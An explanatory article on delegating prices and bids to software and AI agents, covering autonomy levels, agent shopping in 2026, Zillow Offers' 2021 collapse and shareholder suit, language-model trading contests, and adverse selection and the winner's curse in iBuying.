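# What pricing failures teach about letting AI agents set prices and make bids

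## Ways of handing a price or a bid to software

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to decide what a firm charges or offers to pay. The software may be a formula that adds a margin to cost, or a language model (a program trained on text to interpret and write it) that emails suppliers and haggles with customers. A bid is a price that a buyer proposes, such as a cash offer for a house, an order to buy shares, or an amount entered in an auction for advertising space. The principal is the person or firm the software acts for.

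Firms have used crude customer data to set prices for over a century, according to *Comments to Competition Bureau of Canada Regarding Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2025), a submission by the American technology think tank ITIF. They now do so faster, in more detail and with more automation. The OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) describes a steady move to automated pricing over the past decade in travel, entertainment, retail and platform services.

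### Four degrees of autonomy

Autonomy means how much a system may do without a person approving each action. Four degrees cover most arrangements.

1. Software recommends and a person decides. A hotel's program suggests $140 for Friday night, and the manager accepts that or types another figure.
2. Software applies fixed rules. An online shop's program charges one cent less than the cheapest rival, down to a floor of cost plus 5%.
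3. Software learns its own pricing policy. A program tries several prices for a phone charger, records the profit from each and shifts towards the ones that paid.
4. An AI agent runs a whole business task. A language model in charge of an office snack shop picks the stock, emails wholesalers, sets prices and answers complaints, as in Anthropic's Project Vend.

The degrees measure how much authority the software has, which has little to do with how sophisticated it is. A one-line rule can run unattended for months, while an elaborate forecasting model has almost no autonomy if a manager must approve every figure.

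With a fixed rule, the principal can read in advance what the program will do in any situation. With a learning program, the principal supplies only a goal and a list of permitted prices. The program picks a price, observes the profit, becomes more likely to pick prices that were profitable, and still tries the others occasionally. Learning this way can take a very long time. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran learning programs against one another in a simulated market. Programs that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle. A shop that changed its price every hour would take more than eleven years to complete 100,000 rounds.

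The language models in the same experiments adapted much faster. A model's principal states the goal in a written prompt, and the model can guess in words what a rival will do next, whereas an ordinary learning program has only a running tally of results.

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as email, payments and price controls. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent carries a job through without step-by-step instructions, as Ortutay explained in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). An agent that runs a shop may control refunds, discounts and the choice of supplier as well as prices, so the principal can lose money even when every price is right.

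### The five parts of a delegated price

However much autonomy the software has, delegating a price involves five things: a forecast of value, a goal, limits on action, counterparties who respond, and a person who is responsible for the result. The OECD's account of how a pricing algorithm works covers three of them. The software forecasts demand and how strongly buyers react to price, weighs the options against goals such as revenue, profit or market share, and allows for competitors' likely responses. The firm using the software has to set the limits and make someone responsible for the result.

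Poor data will spoil a forecast, but even accurate data can mislead if the market is nonstationary, meaning that its statistical patterns change over time. Suppose a café beside an office tower orders sandwiches based on last year's sales. The tower's largest tenant moves out, and the café throws away half the sandwiches even though every sales record was correct.

Software pursues the quantity set as its goal, which may only roughly match what the principal wants. A shop that sells twenty-dollar notes for nineteen dollars will have high revenue and a growing market share, but it will lose a dollar on every sale. The shop's forecasts are not at fault, and better ones would only increase its losses.

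A hard limit is a bound on price, quantity or spending that the system cannot cross. It works like a prepaid card with $50 on it that a parent gives a teenager. The teenager may still choose badly, but cannot spend more than that.

"Cannot" is the important word in that definition. If a prompt tells an AI agent to spend no more than $50, the agent may misread or forget the instruction, or a seller may persuade it to spend more. A card that declines charges above $50 enforces the limit whatever the agent decides. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a wallet from the payments company Stripe that works this way. It gives the agent a one-time card with controls that can restrict the amount, currency and merchant.

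**Counterparties**, the people and programs on the other side of a deal, react to the price and may know more than the system that set it. Adverse selection is the tendency of better-informed counterparties to accept mainly the offers that are mistaken in their favour. For example, if a dealer offers $5,000, sight unseen, for any ten-year-old car of a certain model, owners whose cars are worth $7,000 will keep them, while owners whose gearboxes are failing will sell.

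When the counterparty is another pricing program, the two can form a feedback loop, in which one program's output becomes the other's input and the other's response becomes input to the first. Something similar happens when two groups in a small restaurant, each wanting only to be heard, talk a little louder than the other. Within ten minutes both groups are shouting.

**Responsibility.** Competition authorities consistently hold companies responsible for the conduct of their automated systems, even when senior managers say they had little insight into how the algorithm worked, according to *Heightened antitrust scrutiny of algorithms and AI*, a review of enforcement by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

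Making a person responsible for a price means little if they can't change it. A person overrides an algorithm when they replace the price it recommended with their own. For example, a hotel's software recommends $120 for Saturday, but the manager knows that a wedding party is coming and enters $180. The same manager may also enter $180 on an empty weekend because they dislike cheap rooms.

Each of the following cases failed at one or more of these parts, and the parts interact. A bad forecast costs little under a tight spending limit, but a great deal when informed sellers can pick out the mistakes. Any firm that makes cash offers by algorithm, as Zillow did before its losses on homes, faces this danger.

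### One wrong price and a wrong pricing policy

A clerk who labels a $41 kettle at $14 gets one price wrong. The shop loses $27 on each kettle sold until somebody notices and changes the label. An error in a pricing policy, the written or learned rule that turns information into prices, produces a new wrong price each time the rule runs. An employee who corrects the kettle's price by hand may find it wrong again after the next update.

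Random errors in individual valuations add up to much less than an error of the same size in the policy behind them. Suppose a used-car firm values 1,000 cars and misses the true value of each by about $500, too high as often as too low. If the errors are independent, most of them offset one another, and the total error is typically about $16,000 ($500 times the square root of 1,000). If the policy instead adds $500 to every valuation, nothing offsets and the total error is $500,000. Even the $16,000 figure assumes that sellers accept offers regardless of the errors in them. Adverse selection breaks that assumption, because sellers are more likely to accept offers that are too high, so the firm buys more of the cars it overvalued.

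A pricing error does more damage in a faster system, because the number of wrong prices is the rate at which the system issues them times the time until somebody intervenes. A clerk who misunderstands a discount rule and reprices forty items an hour issues forty wrong prices in an hour, while a program that makes the same mistake and reprices 50,000 items every ten minutes issues 300,000.

A policy error can also be harder to see, because each price may look reasonable on its own. Nobody would question an offer of $10,500 for a car worth $10,000. The error shows up in the pattern across a thousand such offers, so a reviewer who approves prices one at a time is unlikely to notice it. A learning program adds another difficulty, because it gets sales data only for the prices it sets. If it stops charging $12 after two slow days, it may go months without data showing that the product would have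 sold at $12.

### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

By late 2026 many consumers used AI to decide what to buy, but few let it buy for them. The National Retail Federation, a US trade group, found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend, as Bisaha reported in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction.

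Published figures on "AI shopping" often mix three quantities. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, separates them. AI-referred traffic consists of shoppers who click through to a store from an assistant. AI-influenced sales are purchases in which AI played any part. Agentic orders are those the agent itself placed, and they are the only one of the three that measures delegation.

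AI agents made a tiny share of purchases between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), which cites the *New York Times*. Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same weekend a year earlier, so agents accounted for about one dollar in 2,000, or less if the total grew. Their share of orders was probably even smaller, because their orders were larger, averaging $218 in Forter's network against $98 for direct purchases. At those averages, one dollar in 2,000 is about one order in 4,400. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts the figure at about one in 6,150.

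Agent buying was also growing very fast. Forter counted 197 times as many agentic orders in the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season, though the 2025 number must have been close to zero. More than half of the orders in the week to 29 November came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched only that September. Stripe's head of economic research called agent buying a "three-month-old technology", so a low count in its first holiday season is weak evidence of how much agents will buy in the next one.

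The products on sale left the final step of a purchase to a person. When Muse buys through Stripe's Link wallet, the customer approves the total of every purchase in the chat, according to Stripe, and at shops that do not take Link the agent gets a card that works only for that purchase. OpenAI launched a rival on 13 November that requires a security check for every purchase, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). At launch, only American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro could use it. They review the items and the total, choose a card and confirm with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

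In these products, then, an AI agent does all the searching and form-filling for a task but has the lowest degree of autonomy over the decision to pay. The customer's check catches only some errors. A customer will refuse a total of $900 for a $90 kettle, but cannot tell from the total that another shop was charging $70. Buyers also could not assume that the agent had searched well. Visa gave 22 personal agents 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and according to Wahba only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

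The companies plan to loosen the approval step. Hill wrote that Stripe intends to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without further approval. OpenAI expects its users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Visa and OpenAI had described similar controls in June, including spending caps and merchant restrictions, in Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Customers would then control an agent's spending largely through hard limits instead of approving each purchase.

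There is less evidence about sellers. They routinely use formulas and learning programs to set prices, but it is harder to tell how many let a language model choose the price. Over the 2025 Black Friday weekend, 41% of the requests that developers' AI tools sent to Stripe through one common connection standard were for managing products and prices, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Fintech Stripe Reports Processing $40B in Transactions*. That figure doesn't measure the share of shops' prices that AI tools handled, and a person may already have picked the price that the tool typed in. Bichler and colleagues point to AI vendors' published designs for merchant agents, which connect to a shop's stock and pricing systems and prepare price changes for an operator to approve.

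Open bargaining between agents was still an experiment. Most online sales have a fixed price, as Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* points out, so a shopping agent can usually only accept the price or go elsewhere. Haggling and bidding continue in eBay offers, wholesale sourcing, freight, procurement and advertising auctions. In Project Deal, an internal trial at Anthropic, agents bought and sold 69 employees' belongings without a person approving each deal. Anthropic said the design did not reflect how it thinks firms should deploy agents.

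## Zillow Offers and the housing market of 2021

Zillow is an American property website best known for the Zestimate, a free estimate of a home's value. The Zestimate is an automated valuation model, software that estimates an asset's value from recorded data. In April 2018 the company also became an iBuyer, a firm that makes quick, algorithm-based cash offers for homes and resells them. Its new business, Zillow Offers, made light repairs to the houses it bought before reselling them. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers after heavy losses, even though US home prices had risen by an average of 17.5% over the previous year, according to Input.

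### How Zillow built an offer

*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a lawsuit by Zillow's shareholders, summarises the shareholders' account of how Zillow made offers on homes. An owner looked up the Zestimate and asked Zillow for an offer. Zillow sent a pricing expert, who adjusted the estimate and recommended a figure. Computer models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow combined these into a value for the home and made its initial offer.

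On 25 February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as the initial offer in some markets. In those markets, a pricing expert no longer adjusted the initial offer, so software alone produced it. Zillow's press release presented the change as a sign of its confidence in the Zestimate.

Zillow was also trying to grow quickly. Rich Barton, who returned as chief executive in 2019, had set a target of buying 5,000 homes a month and reaching $20 billion in revenue over five years. Two rivals, Opendoor and Offerpad, had started earlier and were ahead. A target for the number of purchases is flawed because a buyer can always meet it by paying too much.

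### Why the current value was not enough

An iBuyer resells a house within months, so it has less time to recover from slightly overpaying than someone who plans to live there for ten years. Barton said the business depended on accurate forecasts of home prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021). According to the shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow had wanted to be a market maker, a dealer who earns a small, steady margin by buying and reselling quickly. It aimed to keep its average profit or loss per home within 2% of breaking even.

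Suppose a house is worth $400,000 in June and the Zestimate is correct. Zillow expects to sell the house in October, and repairs, interest, upkeep and selling costs will come to $24,000. Zillow's models forecast that prices will rise 1.5% a month, or about 6% over the four months, so the house should sell for $424,000. Zillow can therefore offer the full $400,000 and break even.

Then growth slows to 0.25% a month. The house sells for $404,000 in October and Zillow loses $20,000, or 5% of what it paid, well over the band's $8,000 limit. The whole loss came from the forecast, since the June valuation was perfect and house prices never fell.

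If the repair crews are busy and the sale slips by three months, each extra month might add $2,000 in costs but only $1,000 to the price, for another $3,000 in losses. Zillow could not have avoided the problem by assuming no price growth. It would then have offered $376,000 for a house worth $400,000, and few owners would have sold at that price in a boom.

Every house bought at about the same time shares this error, so it does not average out, just as the $500 added to every used car did not.

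### From underestimating the boom to overpaying

In the spring of 2021 the forecasts were too low. Former employees cited in the shareholders' complaint said that Zillow was "under-modeling" the rise in prices and missing its targets for buying homes. Zillow's chief financial officer, Allen Parker, gave a similar account on the November earnings call, telling analysts that the company had decided to buy faster while its models were not keeping up with the market (Zillow Group, 2021).

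Zillow's low forecasts were profitable at first. Homes sold in the second quarter returned 576 basis points above break-even, or about $23,000 on a $400,000 home, because prices had risen more than Zillow expected when it bought them. That return was nearly three times the upper limit of the band. But low forecasts also produce low offers, which win few homes in a rising market.

On 15 June Zillow announced an upgrade that let the Zestimate react more quickly to current market trends. A model that follows recent trends more closely can also make larger errors when the trend ends.

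Suppose prices have long risen 0.5% a month, then rise 2% a month for six months, then go back to rising 0.5%. One forecaster predicts the next three months by assuming that the average monthly rise of the past three months will continue, while another uses the average of the past twelve. Compounding is small enough to ignore.

| When the forecast is made | Actual rise over the next three months | Forecast from the past 3 months | Forecast from the past 12 months |
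|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through the boom | 6% | 6% | 2.6% |
| Just as the boom ends | 1.5% | 6% | 3.75% |

The quicker forecaster is exactly right in the middle of the boom but 4.5 points too high at the end. The slower one misses much of the boom but overshoots by only half as much. Neither setting is best in both periods, and nobody knows in advance when the boom will end.

The end of a boom is a regime shift, an abrupt and lasting change in a market's statistical patterns. After such a shift, a model that keeps applying the old relationships loses accuracy, a problem called model drift. Retraining on recent data can correct the drift once enough new data exist, but an iBuyer learns how good a purchase was only when it sells the house, and by then it may have bought thousands more.

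A fairly mild change in the market caught Zillow off guard. Parker told analysts that prices were still rising in the second half of 2021, but much more slowly. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public's *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes and cut 25% of its workforce*. Its inventory grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September, as Zillow Group's *Reported Consolidated Results* show, and its borrowing under credit facilities roughly quadrupled to $2.67 billion. Zillow therefore held by far its largest stock of houses just as the forecasts it had relied on to buy them were failing.

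Zillow stopped signing new purchases in mid-October, blaming a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its inventory by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). The write-down was part of its homes division's $422 million pre-tax loss for the quarter.

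Zillow also expected to lose 500 to 700 basis points per home in the fourth quarter, after gaining 576 in the second. Blake (2021), in *Zillow to kill its iBuying program*, quoted the company's figure of about 1,200 basis points for the swing. On a $400,000 home, this meant going from a profit of about $23,000 to an expected loss of $20,000 to $28,000.

Zillow also overestimated its future losses. It had expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, but it actually lost $93 million, according to Input. It sold the homes faster and at smaller losses than it had expected. It still lost about $25,000 on each home before interest, and about $880 million on the whole business, according to The Real Deal (2022).

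### Zillow's explanation and the shareholders'

Zillow blamed unpredictable prices, and Barton said that the difficulty of forecasting them "far exceeds what we anticipated". Through a pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and a record rise in prices, the company's forecasts had been sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Barton told analysts that Zillow could have called these events freak occurrences, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be naive to assume nothing similar would happen again. He also thought the business would need to be ten or twenty times larger to offer competitive prices. At that size, forecast errors like those of 2021 could have endangered the whole company.

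Industry results offer some support for this. The median markup on homes that iBuyers bought and resold fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third, according to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*, and in several cities the typical home sold at a loss. Markups probably fell at other iBuyers too, although Zillow was one of the largest buyers and its overpayments would have lowered the median.

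Shareholders gave a different account in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group*, filed in November 2021. They alleged that managers, under an initiative called Project Ketchup, had deliberately raised offers above what the pricing system recommended. The managers allegedly did this with an overlay, a uniform adjustment added to an algorithm's prices. The details below come from the court's summary of the complaint, and no court has found the allegations to be true.

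From late May or early June to August 2021, overlays allegedly raised offers across all markets by an average of 400 to 800 basis points (4 to 8 percent) above what both the algorithm and the pricing analysts indicated. A later ruling in the same case, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024), describes increases of "as much as seven percent", which is below the top of that range. Purchases more than doubled in a single quarter, which Zillow publicly attributed to better pricing models and strong customer demand.

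The shareholders alleged that overpaying for houses also led to the backlog. To save money, they said, Zillow ordered smaller renovations and paid contractors less for the same work, so many contractors cut back or refused new jobs. Unfinished houses piled up, costing Zillow interest every month and leaving it more exposed to a slowdown. Zillow attributed its capacity problems largely to shortages of labour and supplies, although Parker conceded that it had overestimated how quickly it could expand.

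Both explanations could be right. In the second quarter Zillow's homes were earning almost 6% more than break-even. A manager who thought the models would go on underestimating prices by that much could add about 6% to every offer, buy far more homes and still expect to break even. An overlay of that size amounts to a forecast that the boom will continue. If the June upgrade had already raised the model's estimates, the overlay may also have corrected the same error twice.

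The sizes of the numbers fit this reading but don't prove it. The alleged overlays averaged 4% to 8%, and the expected fourth-quarter loss was 5% to 7%, so without the overlays Zillow might have come close to breaking even on the same houses. However, many owners would have turned down the lower offers. The loss also included repair and holding costs, and adverse selection probably added to it.

If the allegations are true, the algorithm set prices too low in the spring and people then pushed them too high in the summer, so the algorithm was not solely to blame. Adding a uniform overlay changes the pricing policy itself. Unlike the hotel manager who knew about a wedding, a manager who does this adds no knowledge about any particular house.

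A jury will probably never decide between the two accounts. Judge Thomas Zilly refused to dismiss most of the case in December 2022 and certified it as a class action in August 2024. An appeals court upheld the certification, and the Supreme Court turned down Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026). A trial was set for 13 September 2027, but on 27 October 2026 Zillow agreed to settle for $212.5 million, according to Levine (2026), in *Zillow $212.5M Investor Settlement Over Zillow Offers*. At the end of October the settlement still needed the judge's approval, and related suits against Zillow's officers and directors were pending.

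Zillow did not admit wrongdoing, as Stempel reported in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (2026). In its Supreme Court petition, Zillow argued that it had claimed only "progress" on its pricing models, and that press and analyst reports had already disclosed its forecasting trouble seven times, according to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026). Because the dispute was about what Zillow told investors, even a verdict might not have settled how much of the loss came from the overlays and how much from the market.

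### Would a better algorithm have coped?

A slowdown in price growth did not have to ruin an iBuyer. Opendoor was buying and reselling the same kind of house as Zillow in the same months. *iBuyer Market Share Rockets to New High* (2021) calculated each company's net result per home sold. Opendoor's loss per home shrank in 2021 while Zillow's grew, even excluding Zillow's $304 million write-down.

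Whether Opendoor was profitable in 2021 depends on the measure. Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which also exclude pay in shares, were $58 million, but it made a net loss of $662 million. Record price growth helped it for most of the year, and one company's better results cannot show whether they came from its algorithm, its renovation crews or its restraint in bidding.

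Opendoor faced a harder market in 2022. US mortgage rates rose from about 3% in January to about 7% in October, buyers withdrew, and prices fell in many of the cities where Opendoor owned houses. In the third quarter it lost $928 million, including a $573 million write-down of its inventory. Bloomberg reported an estimate by the research firm YipitData that 42% of the homes Opendoor sold in August went for less than it had paid, before counting costs. Opendoor's net loss for the year was about $1.4 billion.

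Opendoor's system coped with the slowdown that ended Zillow Offers and failed in the sharper reversal a year later. A better forecast would have helped Zillow in 2021. But a jump in mortgage rates is very hard to predict from past house sales, and any company holding billions of dollars' worth of houses when rates jump will lose money on them.

An iBuyer can control how much it pays relative to its estimate and how long it holds each house. Opendoor starts from an estimated value and subtracts a spread, a margin to cover its costs and the risk that prices will fall. After the losses of 2022 it widened its spreads, which protected it on each house but made its offers less attractive, and it bought far fewer homes. Under Kaz Nejatian, chief executive since September 2025, it entered 2026 with the opposite plan, to buy many more homes and resell them faster. Reselling a house in six weeks rather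 than six months means forecasting its price over a much shorter period. The plan still depends on finding buyers, and houses take longer to sell in a falling market, when the owner most needs to sell them.

### Language models trading in live markets

Unlike the software Zillow used, a language model can read the news, so it might detect rising interest rates before their effect appears in sales records. Financial markets can quickly test whether it would act on what it read, because a trader finds out within days whether a forecast was right.

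In October 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money for a trading contest called Alpha Arena. The models traded cryptocurrency contracts that let them bet on price rises or falls, often with borrowed money, and no person approved the trades. All six received the same instructions, prices and technical indicators but no news, so the contest tested only whether they could respond to changes in the numbers.

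| Model | Return when the contest ended on 3 November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Together the six models lost about 28% of their money, although Bitcoin finished close to where it had started. DeepSeek's account had more than doubled by late October, while prices were climbing, but it lost nearly all of that gain when they fell. According to Nof1, Claude rarely bet on a fall, which is a costly habit when prices are falling. In trials before the contest, the company also found that several models read a list of prices as running from oldest to newest, even though the prompt labeled it newest to oldest.

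The contest lasted less than three weeks, and each model had only one account and borrowed heavily, so luck could easily have decided the ranking. The results are better evidence that the models of 2025 took large risks than that Qwen's was the best trader.

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 models live prices and news for 50 days and had them divide imaginary money among US shares or among bets on a prediction market. A model's ranking as a chatbot did not predict its returns. Some models changed their holdings sensibly in response to new information, an ability Zillow's pricing system lacked. Fifty days is too short to show whether they would do this when a long boom ends.

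Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested trading strategies built on language models over a longer period, using two decades of past share prices, in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* The strategies were too cautious when the market was rising and too aggressive when it was falling, and they lost heavily in the falls. A test on past prices is weaker evidence than live trading in one respect, because a model may have read about the events during training, but that should have made the falls easier to avoid.

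## Why sellers accept an algorithm's mistaken offers

Zillow's bad forecast affected every house it bought at about the same time. But a valuation model can lose money even in a flat market, and even if its errors average out to zero, because homeowners choose which offers to accept.

In the summer of 2021, Richard Flor talked to an estate agent about listing his rental house in Tolleson, Arizona, for around $390,000. In September he sold it to Zillow for about $412,000. Two weeks later, after light repairs, Zillow listed it for $387,000, according to American Banker's *Zillow's zeal to outbid for homes backfires in flipping fumble*. Flor probably knew more about the house's value than Zillow did, since he had a local agent's opinion of the price, though he wondered whether Zillow knew something he didn't. If Zillow had offered him $22,000 too little, he would have listed the house and Zillow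 would not have bought it.

### How a model that is right on average loses money

Measure everything as a percentage of a house's true value, meaning the price at which the buyer can resell it. The model's estimate equals the true value plus an error *e*, which is positive when the estimate is too high. The buyer subtracts a discount *d* to leave room for a profit:

offer = true value + *e* − *d*

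Assume that the owner knows the true value and would give up an amount *c* for a quick, certain sale. The owner then accepts when *e* is greater than *d* − *c*. The buyer resells at the true value, so, ignoring repairs and interest:

profit per accepted offer = *d* − average *e* among accepted offers

Suppose *d* and *c* are both 3%. Owners accept whenever *e* is positive, so the buyer gets every house it overvalued and none that it undervalued. Suppose also that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5%, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 5% of the true value. The average error among accepted offers is then about 4%. The buyer allowed only 3%, so it loses about 1% per house, or $4,000 on a $400,000 home.

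With a standard deviation of 2%, the average error on accepted offers is about 1.6% and the buyer gains about 1.4%. The buyer breaks even at a standard deviation of about 3.8%. A modest difference in accuracy therefore determines whether the buyer makes money, even though all three models are right on average.

Asking for a bigger discount would help the buyer less than one might expect. In the table, the standard deviation stays at 5% and the value of a quick sale stays at 3%.

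| Discount | Owners who accept | Average error among accepted offers | Profit per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | 4.0% | −1.0% |
| 5% | 34% | 5.3% | −0.3% |
| 6.3% | 25% | 6.3% | 0 |
| 8% | 16% | 7.6% | +0.4% |

Discounting offers by five more points raises the buyer's profit by only 1.4 points and cuts its purchases by two-thirds. The owners who still accept are the ones whose houses the model overvalued most.

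A change in the market can hurt the buyer even if its model is as accurate as before. When houses sell within days, an owner gives up little by listing with an agent. If the value of a quick sale falls from 3% to 1% and the discount stays at 3%, the buyer's loss per house grows from 1% to 2.3%.

The buyer does worse when owners know more than it does about what their houses are worth. Real owners don't know the exact value, which protects the buyer. Suppose the errors in owners' estimates are as large as the model's and independent of them. Some owners then accept low offers by mistake and others refuse high ones, so the average error in accepted offers falls to 2.8% and the buyer makes about 0.2%.

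### Several bidders and the winner's curse

An owner who collects several offers can pick out a mistaken one without knowing what the house is worth, just by taking the highest. The highest offer tends to come from the company that overestimated the house's value the most, an effect known as the winner's curse.

When companies bid what they estimate something is worth, the winner overpays by more on average as the number of bidders grows, even if their estimates are no less accurate. Suppose their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5%. The winner then overpays by an average of about 4.2% with three bidders, 5.8% with five and 7.7% with ten. These averages are proportional to the standard deviation, so doubling it would double them.

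The remedy is bid shading, which means bidding less than one's estimate because the winning estimate is probably too high. If five bidders each shade by 5.8%, the bidder with the highest estimate still wins but pays the true value on average. To make a profit, bidders must shade further, and some owners will then refuse every offer.

A bidder that shades loses more auctions when its rivals don't. If only one of the five bidders shades by 5.8%, it wins about one auction in 29 instead of one in five. It still overpays by about 3.5% in the auctions it wins, because it beats four unshaded bids only when its own estimate is far too high. It could shade more until its wins became profitable, but it would then win too few auctions for a company trying to buy 5,000 homes a month, as Zillow was.

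These figures assume independent errors. Companies that value houses from the same sales records will make some of the same mistakes, so their bids will be closer together and the winner's curse will be weaker. But every bid will still contain the shared mistakes, and an informed owner can take advantage of them.

### Which houses iBuyers bought

*Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) combines property deeds and listings from 2013 to 2018 to study iBuyers in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, a suburb of Atlanta. The data include more than 6,000 purchases and sales by iBuyers.

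The iBuyers resold houses for about 5% more than they had paid, before costs such as repairs, interest and tax. Most of this spread came from buying cheaply. They paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar houses in the same zip code and quarter, or about $9,000 less on an average house, and sold for 1.6% more than other sellers did. Hidden faults probably don't explain the low purchase prices, because the iBuyers resold the houses at a premium a few months later with little renovation. Buchak and colleagues conclude that owners accepted less in order to sell quickly, since an ordinary listing took about 90 days to sell.

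To find out whether iBuyers priced by algorithm, the researchers tested how well a simple formula could reproduce the prices. The formula used recorded traits such as floor area, age and lot size, along with the zip code and quarter of the sale. It explained over 80% of the variation in prices in iBuyer transactions but only 68% in others. Other buyers were apparently responding to things missing from the records, such as the view or a neighbour's neglected house. However, iBuyers also chose fairly standard houses, which may explain part of the gap.

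That choice is evidence of adverse selection. The researchers fitted a pricing formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, and used it to identify the kinds of house that such formulas price badly, including houses on large lots. Even where they were active, iBuyers bought none of the hardest-to-price quarter of houses. Among the houses they did buy, they earned their lowest returns on the ones that were harder to price, as one would expect if the owners knew something the algorithm didn't account for.

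iBuyers also avoided houses that were likely to sell slowly, although the owners of those houses had the most to gain from an instant offer. An empty house costs money every month, and nobody is living there to notice a leaking roof. These costs force the iBuyer to offer less, and a lower offer puts off the owners of good houses first.

Buchak and colleagues built a mathematical model of a housing market to measure how much each obstacle matters. In the model, some houses have a hidden defect that the owner knows about. The iBuyer gets an imperfect signal of whether a house has the defect, makes an offer and closes the sale in 15 days. Some owners are in a hurry, while others can wait for an ordinary sale. The researchers chose the model's settings to match the 2018 data, including the iBuyers' market share of about 5%. They then changed one or two features at a time.

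| Change to the iBuyer | Market share in the model |
|---|---|
| None | About 5% |
| Its signal carries no information about quality | Just above 1% |
| It takes 10 days longer to close | Below 1% |
| It takes 90 days to close | 0% |
| It can rent the house out until it sells | About 14% |

When the signal gets worse, the iBuyer lowers its offers to cover the extra defects. More owners of good houses then list with an agent instead, so a larger share of the houses it buys are defective, and it has to lower its offers again. Careful inspections would improve the signal, but they take time, and the owners most willing to sell to an iBuyer are in a hurry.

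Even with perfect technology, iBuyers could handle only about 20% of sales, according to the study. A buyer that knows everything about a house still has to leave it empty until it sells, while owners who are in no hurry can live in their homes and wait for a better price.

The market shares in the table come from a model. It predicted the effect of iBuyers on local house prices fairly accurately, but it underestimated their effect on how quickly homes sell. It predicted that their arrival would raise the share of homes selling within two weeks by 0.14 percentage points, while the researchers estimated 1.57 from the data. The direction of the model's results is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

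Tomasz Piskorski, who worked on the study, later wrote for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% of a home's value can make an iBuyer's market share collapse. The worked example above gave a break-even point of 3.8%. The two calculations use different assumptions, but in both, an error most homeowners would consider small is enough to ruin the business.

### Telling adverse selection from a bad forecast

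Zillow blamed its losses on unpredictable prices, but adverse selection would also have left it holding houses worth less than it had paid. Comparing the offers that sellers accepted with those they refused would help separate the two explanations. A bad market forecast would make both groups of offers too high, whereas adverse selection would make the accepted offers worse for Zillow than the refused ones.

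Zillow tracked what happened to the houses it failed to buy. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), the shareholders' main filing against the company, quotes Zillow executives on the sale prices. In February 2021 Stan Humphries, the chief analytics officer, told Bloomberg television that houses whose owners had turned Zillow down were selling within 1% of its offers. He took this as proof that the offers were very accurate. Two weeks later Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, said the prices were "virtually the same".

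This check is much weaker than it sounds when most owners refuse. Rich Barton told analysts that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer had sold to Zillow, according to Zillow Group. Suppose Zillow's offers matched market value on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, and the 10% who accepted were the owners with the most generous offers. Zillow would then have overpaid for the houses it bought by an average of 8.8%. Because a large error on one house in ten balances a small error on the other nine, its offers for the other 90% would have been only about 1% too low on average, and Humphries would have seen almost the same reassuring figure.

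The 8.8% is a worst case, because many owners surely refused for reasons unrelated to valuation errors, such as deciding not to move. The calculation shows only that offers can be accurate on the houses whose owners refuse and still be very bad on the houses whose owners accept.

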